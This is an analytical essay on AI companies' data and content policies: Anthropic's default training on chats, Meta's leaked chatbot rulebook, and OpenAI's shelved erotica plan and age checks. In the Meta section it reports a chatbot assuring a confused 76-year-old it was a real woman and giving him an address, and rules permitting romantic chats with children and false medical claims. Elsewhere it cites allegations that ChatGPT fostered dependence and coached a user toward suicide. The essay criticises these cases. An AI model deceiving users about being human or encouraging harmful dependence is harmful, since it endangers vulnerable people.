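Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) reversed this for its free and paid consumer plans, while business, government and education customers kept their existing terms. Existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch labelled "Help improve Claude". ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* points out that the switch was already on. Users could postpone the decision by clicking "Not now", but they had to choose by a deadline to keep using Claude. Early reports gave the deadline as 28 September, and Anthropic's page now gives it as 8 October.

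Anthropic may keep new and resumed chats for five years if a user leaves the switch on, and for 30 days if not. If someone chats at a steady rate, the company eventually holds about 61 times as much under the longer period. Turning the switch off later stops future use of the chats but does not remove anything from models already trained on them. Anthropic also keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years. The switch was still on by default a year later.

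Anthropic said the data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning and make it better at detecting scams and abuse. It promised to filter or obscure sensitive data and not to sell users' data. The pop-up was much better notice than a line in a privacy policy, because users had to respond to it to keep using Claude. But Anthropic had preselected the answer it preferred, which was to allow training.

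### How common the default is

King and colleagues analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its chatbot because its written policies did not mention AI training. In March 2026, King said the same about all six to Kantrowitz, who writes about technology companies and was surprised to learn it (*Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings*, 2026). In September, Engadget found that training was turned on by default in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok.

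A broader audit, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026), examined 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026. A training opt-out would make sense for 29 of the products, and 18 of those had a documented one. The audit did not count how many products train on users' data by default, and some of the other 11 may not train on it at all. But the documentation stated the default for only 40% of all the privacy settings and actions the audit found, so even someone who reads it often can't tell what will happen if they do nothing.

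Training on people's posts and chats by default is not a mere convention under the substitution test, though it is common enough to look like one. If every developer asked first, developers would have less data and people who never open a settings page would have more privacy. The practice is also not universal. King and colleagues note that Apple does not train its AI on users' data, and that developers usually exclude business customers' data unless those customers opt in. A hospital or a bank has lawyers who would object to the consumer default. If the choice of default mattered as little as the choice between driving on the left and driving on the right, developers would have no reason to offer the opposite default to customers with more bargaining power.

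### Why a default is not neutral

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 100 like training on their chats enough to switch it on, 100 dislike it enough to switch it off, and 800 never open the settings. With no change in anyone's opinion, the company can use the chats of 100 people if training is off by default and 900 if it is on.

The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be donors and varied only the default. 42% ended up as donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default. The difference between real countries was even larger. In Germany, which had an opt-in system, 12% of people counted as having consented, compared with 99.98% in Austria, which had an opt-out system.

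This was one online experiment with a hypothetical question, and the national figures partly reflect the law itself, since an Austrian who has never thought about donation counts as having consented. Consent on paper also doesn't automatically lead to transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, found that presumed consent is only one of many factors in how many organs hospitals transplant.

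Later research supports the general point but not any particular number. A 2019 meta-analysis pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, according to the researchers' summary for Columbia Business School. When two options are otherwise equally popular, that is roughly the difference between 37% and 63% of people choosing a given option, depending on which is the default. But *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) stresses how uneven the results were. About 98% of the variation between studies came from real differences rather than chance, and many studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

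In April 2021, Apple made a change closer to the case of chat data. Until then, iPhone apps could track a person across other companies' apps unless the owner had found and used a setting to limit it. Afterwards, each app had to ask permission. Industry estimates vary, but they suggest that well under half of owners had used the old setting and that more than half of those asked refused. The difference can't be attributed to the default alone, because people now had to answer a question, and the word "track" in it may have put some of them off.

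In the organ-donation experiment, people who had no default answered much like those who had to opt out, so silence under an opt-out was a fair guide to what people would say if asked, but on iPhones it was a poor guide. Evidence that defaults are powerful therefore can't show which default suits people better, and an opt-in can misrepresent people's wishes as badly as an opt-out. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) argues that people construct such preferences in response to the question. If so, some users have no settled wish about training that a default could respect or override.

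Surveys suggest that many users don't know they have a choice. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. Only 14% knew they could opt out of training, and 76.5% were unsure. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) reports another British survey, in which 7% of 211 users said they had opted out. If the two samples were comparable, about half of those who knew of the option had used it. People who care about privacy are more likely to find out about the option, so this doesn't mean that half of all users would refuse. But the 7% figure doesn't show that the other 93% agree, either. Many people in the second survey also wrongly believed that a model could unlearn their information after they opted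 out.

Anthropic could have learned what its own users wanted by showing them the same pop-up with neither answer selected.

### Weighing a company's interests against its users'

Under the GDPR, silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. Companies that train by default in Europe therefore rely on a different legal ground, legitimate interest. King and colleagues found that every developer in their sample that mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interest. A company using this ground doesn't have to show that anyone agreed, but it must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim.

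Whether a company needs the data depends on how it describes its aim. Anthropic built a leading chatbot when the only user chats it trained on came from people who had opted in, so training by default isn't necessary for that. It may be necessary for building the best possible chatbot, or one that understands how people in a particular region write.

The final step provides no common measure for weighing a better chatbot against someone's old posts about a divorce. Under the same law, the Cologne judges gave weight to the posts already being public, while Malta's regulator thought that people had shared them to socialise and that using them to train AI was a substantial change of purpose. The legal ground can also fail. King and colleagues cite Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition system from people's faces without their consent. European authorities have prohibited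 its business.

Legitimate interest is an honest way to frame the question, because a company must give reasons for overriding people's preferences instead of pretending they have agreed. But the company is the first to weigh its own interests against its users', and most of them never see the result. Scripps News notes that no US federal law guarantees a full right to opt out of AI training.

### When the harm to each person is small

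A supporter of the default can argue that a well-publicised opt-out shows people enough respect when each of them has little to lose. One person's requests for recipes make almost no difference to a model trained on billions of examples, and nobody is likely to trace anything in it back to them. Everyone who uses the model may benefit if it improves. Asking for consent also takes time. If 100 million people each spent 30 seconds on the question, that would add up to more than 800,000 hours, mostly on a matter that few of them care about. On this view, a company should tell people clearly about the default and make it easy to refuse, but it needn't ask everyone for consent. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, found a stark disconnect between the concerns of 300 American ChatGPT users and their behaviour, which may mean that the users aren't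 very worried or that the settings are hard to find.

This is a good argument for many chats, and the Anthropic pop-up came fairly close to meeting its conditions. The argument works less well for people who tell a chatbot about an illness or a crime. Harm can be small on average when nearly everyone is unharmed but a few people are seriously harmed. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents acting on their own had taken 53 images from its training data and posted them on image-hosting sites. ChatGPT users had supplied all of the images. The links were unlisted, and most of the images have since come down. OpenAI had tried to anonymize them but declined to say whether any identified real people. Fifty-three images is a tiny number for a product of ChatGPT's size, but the harm to anyone pictured could still be serious.

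### Unpublished research

Scientists who use AI tools may also risk losing credit for their ideas. Suppose a mathematician works for months on a famous unsolved problem using an AI company's coding tool. Before she publishes, the company announces a solution that uses the same method, and she suspects that its researchers or its model got the idea from her.

The company replies that its researchers never saw her work and that its model did not train on her prompts. Both claims may be true, because scientists working on the same problem often find the same thing independently, but she can't easily check them.

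The small-harm argument misses a concern her case raises. A researcher's unpublished idea may represent years of work, and its value depends on the researcher publishing it first. That value is no smaller because the company also holds a billion other conversations.

Letting users opt out of training would not remove this concern. Staff could still hear about an idea, and they may still be able to read the chat, since only 6 of the 30 products that Kochar and colleagues audited let users opt out of human review. An opt-out also doesn't address what a company owes its customers when it competes with them for the same discovery. Scientific journals have faced a similar problem and expect referees not to use the unpublished papers they review. An AI company could promise that people who choose or direct its research projects will not see customers' work, and let an independent auditor inspect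 the access records when a researcher complains.

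## Meta's rulebook for its chatbots

Smith (2025) reported that Meta hires contractors to read some of people's conversations with its chatbots and help improve the replies. An internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, set out which replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Reuters made the document public in August 2025 in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025).

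Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rulebook, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story carried by Global News. It covered the assistant Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Under these rules, a reply could be acceptable without being "ideal or even preferable". Meta confirmed the document was genuine.

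### Children and the line at 13

The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. In an example quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta Told AI to Go Ahead and Be ‘Sensual’ With Kids*, a user calls the chatbot "my love" and mentions still being in high school, and the approved reply begins a bedroom scene. According to Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, chatbots could not describe sexual actions to a child during role play or describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

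The number 13 probably comes from the main American law on children's online privacy, which restricts collecting data about children under 13. Meta does not allow anyone younger than that on its platforms, though WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) notes that some children get in with false birth dates. For data collection, 13 is a conventional cutoff, and 12 or 14 would have worked about as well.

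The reasons for that cutoff don't support using it to decide when a chatbot may tell a child they are desirable. A 14-year-old may understand a privacy notice well enough to agree to it, but that has no bearing on whether a company's product should flirt with her. The cutoff was also a strange choice for Meta's own users, because it gave extra protection to children under 13, who were not supposed to be there, and none to the 13- to 17-year-olds whom Meta let in.

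Under the substitution test, an age line at 18 would have protected those teenagers better, and Meta would have lost any chatbot use that came from their romantic chats. That loss may have mattered to the company. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) cites current and former employees who said the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on increasing chatbot use.

### No requirement to be accurate

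In another example, a chatbot tells someone that advanced colon cancer "is typically treated by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals". Meta's staff noted that this was obviously incorrect but still marked it as permitted, "because there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

This is a clear case of the first error. Meta writes its own policies, so the absence of a requirement shows only that Meta had not adopted one. A contractor therefore should not mark the reply as a violation, but the missing requirement does not justify the company in misleading a cancer patient.

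On a more sympathetic reading, "permitted" might have meant only that factual mistakes were another team's job. No chatbot is always right, contractors are not doctors, and a company might have separate teams for dangerous content and factual mistakes. But a reviewer needs no medical training to reject an answer that the company's own staff have already called obviously incorrect.

The rules did prohibit definitive medical advice with phrases such as "I recommend", and chats began with a warning that information might be inaccurate. Neither measure helps much, because a patient who believes the claim about crystals is in the same danger with or without the words "I recommend". Meta took more care with public figures. A chatbot could write a false article saying that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, but only if it added that the claim was untrue.

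Horwitz also found nothing in the document to stop chatbots from telling users that they were real people, or from proposing to meet them.

### Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who had had a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. He chatted on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta itself had created. The chatbot turned the conversation romantic and suggested that they meet. When he asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, it assured him that she was and gave him an address in New York.

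On the evening of 25 March 2025, after his family had tried all day to keep him at home, he hurried off to catch a train. He fell near a car park, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

The transcript, which his family gave to Reuters, shows what the chatbot told him. The death certificate lists blunt force injuries of the neck as the cause of death, but doesn't explain why he fell. He was rushing in the dark with a suitcase, and his poor health may have contributed. No one can be sure that a truthful answer would have kept him at home, though his daughter thinks it would probably have stopped him from believing that a woman was waiting for him.

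A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under her name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the name. Meta declined to comment on his death.

The objection to Meta's rules would hold whatever caused Wongbandue's fall. Even if he had reached New York, found nobody and come home safely, the chatbot would have deceived a confused man who had asked it a direct question. By the time Horwitz wrote, several states, including New York and Maine, had passed laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves. Four months after the death, Billie was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates.

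### "Inconsistent with our policies"

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the examples involving children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies, and have been removed". He said the policies prohibited sexualising children and admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Meta chatbot flirting with children requires investigation, senator says* (2025), the company distinguished the policies from "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" by teams working through hypothetical situations.

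This reply addresses whether the examples broke a rule, but it is odd even on that question, because the examples were part of the instructions. A contractor who accepted a romantic reply to a high-school student would have been following an approved document.

The reply does not address whether the conduct was wrong. If Meta's broader policies had allowed romantic chats with children, the examples would have been consistent with them, but a chatbot courting a 14-year-old girl would have been just as bad for her. Stone also told Reuters that such conversations should never have been allowed, which comes closer to answering that question.

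Checking passages only for consistency with policy also gives no reason to fix a bad policy. As of August 2025, Meta had not changed the provisions that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role play with adults, and it had no comment on a passage about race. Meta permitted the crystals example because it had no relevant policy, so the example could not be inconsistent with its policies.

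Two weeks later another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). Her reply was better than Stone's because she criticized the rules themselves.

Internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in court make it less likely that the examples were a mistake. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18, saying he did not think it "advisable or defensible". In March 2024, two employees discussed work on romance chatbots that under-18s would be able to use. One wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls but managers had refused, citing a decision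 by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking. The filing includes nothing written by Zuckerberg. According to one message, he wanted explicit conversations blocked for at least younger teenagers and agreed with Sinha about characters under 18. Still, the messages suggest that people at Meta had argued about romance and teenagers long before the document leaked, and that some had asked the moral question directly.

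### From users' posts to a company's own words

Much of the rulebook's language resembles Meta's older rules for what people may post. The first version of Facebook's Community Standards banned hate speech, which it described as singling people out by characteristics such as race, according to The Future of Free Speech (2023). A year later the company narrowed this to "attacks". The stated goal of Meta's current *Community Standards* is to create a place for expression and give people a voice, and its *Hateful Conduct* policy lists things that users must not post. Meta also gives moderators internal guidance with sample posts, which staff mark "Allow" in the guidance The Intercept (2025) obtained and "Non-violating" in Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people*.

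The chatbot rules likewise labelled sample outputs acceptable or unacceptable. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", as long as these did not dehumanise anyone. A chatbot could therefore write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The unacceptable version, quoted in Mediaite's *Meta Updates AI After Bombshell Report Reveals ‘Sensual’ Chats with Kids*, makes the same argument and then compares Black people to monkeys.

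When a moderator allows an offensive post, Meta leaves up something a person chose to say. There are good reasons to be lenient here, because people should be able to speak their minds and a company that polices billions of posts will sometimes silence someone who did nothing wrong. But when a chatbot produces an offensive paragraph, Meta's own product has written it. If the chatbot refuses, the user can still write it himself.

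Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage on race. She distinguished between a company letting a user post troubling content and producing it itself. She told Reuters that the law on this was unsettled, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question". Senator Ron Wyden drew the same distinction about Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He argued in The Hill's *Meta faces backlash over ‘sensual’ chatbot conversations with children* that it does not protect chatbots, because the company creates their responses.

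According to a meeting summary in the New Mexico filing, Zuckerberg wanted to present Meta's approach to chatbots in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship". Those principles make sense for people's posts and have some force when adults choose what to discuss with a chatbot, but a company does not censor anyone by stopping its chatbot from flirting with a 14-year-old.

Hosting and producing overlap here, because users build most of the chatbots on Meta's platforms by customising a template and so are partly responsible for what those chatbots write. A novelist may want dialogue for a racist character, and a teacher may want an example of bad race science to refute. Meta's rules for posts already allow people to repeat hate speech in order to condemn it, and a chatbot rule could make similar exceptions. The reported example on race involved no such purpose.

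### The case for a rulebook

Any company whose chatbots hold millions of conversations needs written rules. Without them, reviewers would decide by personal taste and treat similar conversations differently. Managers can also correct a bad written rule more easily than an unwritten habit.

A company that lets people make pictures for horror stories has to draw a line somewhere, and an example on each side shows reviewers where it is. Rules for such borderline cases tend to look ugly or absurd in isolation. Under Meta's rules, one acceptable response to a request for a topless Taylor Swift was a picture of her holding an enormous fish. If a user asked for a picture of "kids fighting", the image generator could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not one small girl impaling another. It could show a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not using it on her.

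Some conversations with teenagers are borderline too, such as when a 15-year-old asks how to tell a classmate that she likes him. But the need for a rulebook does not justify letting a chatbot play her boyfriend, which is not a borderline case.

Written standards also give outsiders something to criticise. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the contents grim, but he also called documents like this some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave, and wanted AI companies to be more open about such decisions. This defence of written standards would be stronger if Meta had published the rules. Outsiders saw them only because of a leak, and the company declined to release the revised version.

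### What followed

In late August 2025, Meta announced that its chatbots would no longer discuss romance, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes revised guidelines for contractors, which prohibited romantic role play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. The guidelines also prohibited advice to minors about romantic or intimate physical contact. Read literally, the ban on advice could stop a chatbot from helping a 16-year-old who wants to know how to refuse a kiss. According to Fox News, a separate ban on sexualising children under 13 "in any way" remained, but the age limit mattered less because the ban on romantic role play now covered everyone under 18.

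Meta announced parental controls in October 2025, including a way to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). In January 2026 it announced that teenagers everywhere would lose access to the characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use the Meta AI assistant (The Decoder, *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*). In July it added alerts for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with the AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). Since October parents have been able to see the topics their children ask about in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

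The day after the Reuters story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in effect. In another letter, Senator Markey (2025) urged Meta to bar minors from using its chatbots. According to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, forty-four state attorneys general called for stronger standards, and Zuckerberg declined to testify at a Senate hearing. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, began an inquiry into companion chatbots from Meta and several other companies.

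The largest penalties concerned Meta's social media platforms. *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* (Batt, 2026) recounts that a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million in penalties in March 2026 because Meta had misled the public about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August, Meta agreed to pay a group of states up to $17 billion over ten years but denied their allegations. The terms WYSO reported include time limits and night-time blocks for minors on Facebook and Instagram, but do not mention chatbots.

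Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* that New York and California enacted laws on AI and child safety in October 2026. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reports that nearly every state attorney general urged Congress that autumn to pass further protections for minors online.

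## OpenAI's plan for sexual content in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its plan for sexual conversations openly and limited it to adults, whereas Meta's rules on romance and children became public through a leak. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, following a principle to "treat adult users like adults". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the resulting criticism from the businessman Mark Cuban, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He wanted OpenAI to set boundaries as society does for R-rated films.

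In his reply, Altman treats the dispute as being about social boundaries, but people disagreed about several things. One was whether adults may read erotica that a chatbot writes for them. Critics also asked how many minors would get access by mistake, and whether a chatbot harms people who grow attached to it.

### From announcement to shelving

OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec, its rulebook for its models' behaviour, in May 2024. Many users and developers then asked for a "grown-up mode", according to an OpenAI text quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?* The February 2025 version still prohibited erotica in general but made an exception for creative and other suitable contexts. In August 2025, Altman told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI mostly resisted features that would increase growth but serve users badly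 in the long run. Asked for an example, he said, "we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet", according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*.

Altman's October announcement surprised his staff. It came hours after OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside advisers on wellbeing and AI. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the plan, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The advisers thought erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One of them, citing users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it would go ahead.

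OpenAI planned to allow sexual content only as text, which a spokesperson described as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which engineers struggled to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought it would earn too little to justify the damage to the company's reputation.

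OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026 after two delays. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, as AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports. In September, the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

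### The case for leaving adults alone

Altman had a serious argument for the plan. Adults disagree, often on religious grounds, about whether erotica is degrading, harmless or good for people. In many countries they can legally buy a novel with explicit scenes, and someone who privately asks ChatGPT for a similar story involves nobody else. If OpenAI refuses, it imposes one view of sexual morality on users around the world who never chose that view and cannot vote it out. A bookshop that doesn't stock erotica has less power over what people read, because its customers can easily go to another shop, but a few companies run most of the leading chatbots.

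OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument. It says that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". On this view, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without having to justify selling tobacco.

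These are good reasons for restraint, but they are moral reasons. They depend on the beliefs that adults are entitled to run their private lives and that anyone who restricts other people's choices needs some authority to do so. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) described the aim as "extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". John Stuart Mill defended a similar principle at length in *On Liberty* (1859) because many of his readers rejected it.

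OpenAI can allow erotica without taking a position on whether it is good, but it cannot avoid taking one on whether adults should be able to get it from ChatGPT. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation holds that even adults should not engage in erotic role play with chatbots. OpenAI would have rejected that view by launching the feature, and it overrides the wishes of adults who want erotica by refusing to provide it. The liberal view that adults should have access may well be right, but it is also a substantive moral position.

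Under the substitution test, banning erotica is not interchangeable with allowing it, because adults who want erotica would lose it even if every chatbot followed the ban. The exact age limit is closer to a convention. OpenAI chose 18 for ChatGPT, while American cinemas require people under 17 to bring a parent or guardian to R-rated films, and either age would be defensible.

The comparison with films supports having an age limit, but it doesn't help much with the rest of the dispute. A ratings board can watch a film before its release, and every audience sees the same film. Nobody can rate a chatbot conversation before it happens. A chatbot can also reply to a lonely user and remember what he told it last week, which a film can't do.

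### Where that argument stops

The argument does not cover children, as both Mill and Altman accepted, and it does not require a company to tolerate harm to other people. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that OpenAI intended to keep its ban on harmful uses such as deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. A company can consistently ban sexual deepfakes while allowing sexual fiction, because the person in a deepfake has not consented.

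OpenAI's lack of a mandate also limits what it may permit, since nobody elected the company to decide how many children may reach erotic chats by mistake. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis made a similar point in a different dispute in October 2026, after Altman said the world should accept that some bad things, such as cyberattacks and scams, will happen in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom. DeSantis answered that a handful of technology oligarchs should not make that decision for everyone, according to Digi24's *Sam Altman spune că lumea trebuie să accepte și „lucruri rele”*.

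OpenAI's lack of a mandate to police adults does not oblige it to build whatever they might enjoy. A general-purpose writing tool that refuses to write a love scene interferes with what its user is trying to do. But a company needs no public mandate to decide against developing a seductive animated companion, because it is only leaving one product unmade.

### What a 12% error rate means

ChatGPT has to estimate a user's age before it can treat adults and children differently. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software that estimates age from the user's stated age, how old the account is, when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for under-18s.

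NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classed about 12% of minors as adults at one stage of testing. By internal estimates, roughly 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If the 12% rate applied to all of them, the system would class 12 million minors as adults, largely the same ones from week to week.

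The real number could be much lower. Anyone who gives an age under 18 gets the teenage version, whatever the software predicts. If 60 million of the 100 million minors gave their true age, and the software misjudged 12% of the other 40 million, 4.8 million would be treated as adults. But the software might do worse with teenagers who lie, since stated age is one of the signals it uses. Many of those it misjudged would never ask for erotica, though the ones who wanted it would have a reason to keep trying.

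The 12% figure doesn't measure how often the software mistakes adults for children. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% for all users, which is a different measure. To let a smaller share of minors through, the software usually has to treat more doubtful cases as children, including some adults. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 and 700 million adults. Apart from the 100 million minors and the 12%, the figures in this table are invented.

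| | Looser check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Minors classed as adults | 12% (12 million) | 4% (4 million) |
| Adults classed as minors | 3% (21 million) | 10% (70 million) |

The stricter check keeps 8 million more minors out and puts 49 million more adults in the teenage version, or about six adults for each minor. Those adults would lose access to other material as well as erotica. Altman said the teenage version would not discuss suicide even in creative writing, so a novelist whom the software mistook for a 16-year-old couldn't get help with a scene about it.

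Adults misjudged as minors can correct the mistake by sending a live selfie or a government identity document to an outside company, Persona, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them. This is a small nuisance for most people, but a bigger problem for those who lack suitable documents or fear a record connecting their name with a request for erotica. Adults who use ChatGPT the way teenagers do probably bear more of the burden, because they are the most likely to be misjudged. Altman called asking for identification "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile.

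As with compute thresholds, weighing the mistakes requires a moral judgment as well as measurement. A company has to decide how many adults it should inconvenience to protect one more child, and the answer depends partly on how much harm erotic text does to a 15-year-old who could probably find worse elsewhere online. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Both may be true, but 12% isn't acceptable just because other companies do the same.

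OpenAI could have reduced the conflict by requiring proof of age only from people who wanted to turn on erotica. Other adults would not have had to prove their age, and a teenager mistaken for an adult would still have had to pass Persona's age check.

Sorting users correctly protects teenagers only if the version they get is safer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that testers from the non-profit Common Sense Media found that the product's protections did not work as advertised. Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programmes, said the teen version did not behave very differently from the earlier version, including in whether it acted like a child's friend.

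### Whether attachment harms users

The advisers worried about dependence in adults as well as children. Attachment and erotica are separate issues, since a user may fall in love with ChatGPT without discussing sex, or read an explicit story without thinking of the chatbot as a companion. 404 Media quotes Amanda Askell, who works on ethical questions at Anthropic, as saying after Altman's announcement that AI romance worried her more than AI erotica, because romance could leave users vulnerable to the company in many ways.

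Some people clearly do become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in 2025, users complained of losing friends and romantic partners, and almost 6,000 signed a petition to keep the old model. In a survey of 1,012 American adults by a counselling company, nearly one in three said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That figure seems surprisingly high. Neither the survey nor the petition shows that attachment is harmful, and the petitioners said that GPT-4o benefited them.

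OpenAI's employees identified several ways the plan might do harm, including compulsive use and the loss of real relationships. Families have sued the company over users' deaths. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) describes one suit, which alleges that ChatGPT became a man's confidante and later coached him towards suicide. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust. These are allegations. ChatGPT had no adult mode at the time, so keeping erotica out would not by itself prevent such attachments.

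How often attachment harms people, and whether erotica makes it more likely, are open empirical questions, but what to do before they are answered is a moral question. A liberal will want to leave the choice to adults, who may already risk their own health by drinking or boxing. But drinkers know roughly what alcohol does, while ChatGPT's users don't know what a year of intimate conversation will do to them. OpenAI also decides how affectionate the chatbot is, and may profit if they use it for longer. Altman had given a sex bot as an example of a feature that would increase growth at the expense of users' long-term interests.

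It matters whether the user or the chatbot starts the romance. An adult who asks for a love story has made a choice, but a chatbot that tells him, unprompted, that it will miss him puts pressure on his next choice. OpenAI said it was training its models to discourage exclusive emotional bonds and encourage relationships with other people. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) goes further, stating that the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

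*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that the teenage version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. This argument is too broad, because an adult may want romantic language, which gives OpenAI a reason to allow it. OpenAI has no comparable reason to let a chatbot encourage dependence in a user of any age.

### Research before a decision

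In October 2025 Altman treated sexual content as a matter of where society draws its boundaries. By March 2026 OpenAI wanted research, partly because hard data on the effects were lacking, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). That was an improvement on the question of attachment, because agreeing on boundaries can't establish the facts about attachment.

A useful study would give erotica to a random half of the adults who had proved their age and asked for it, then ask both groups a year later how lonely they felt and how much time they spent with friends. Without random assignment, researchers might blame erotica for loneliness that had led people to seek it out. They could also vary how affectionate the chatbot was separately from whether it wrote erotica, to learn which of the two mattered. Since OpenAI would have money at stake, outsiders should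 analyse the results.

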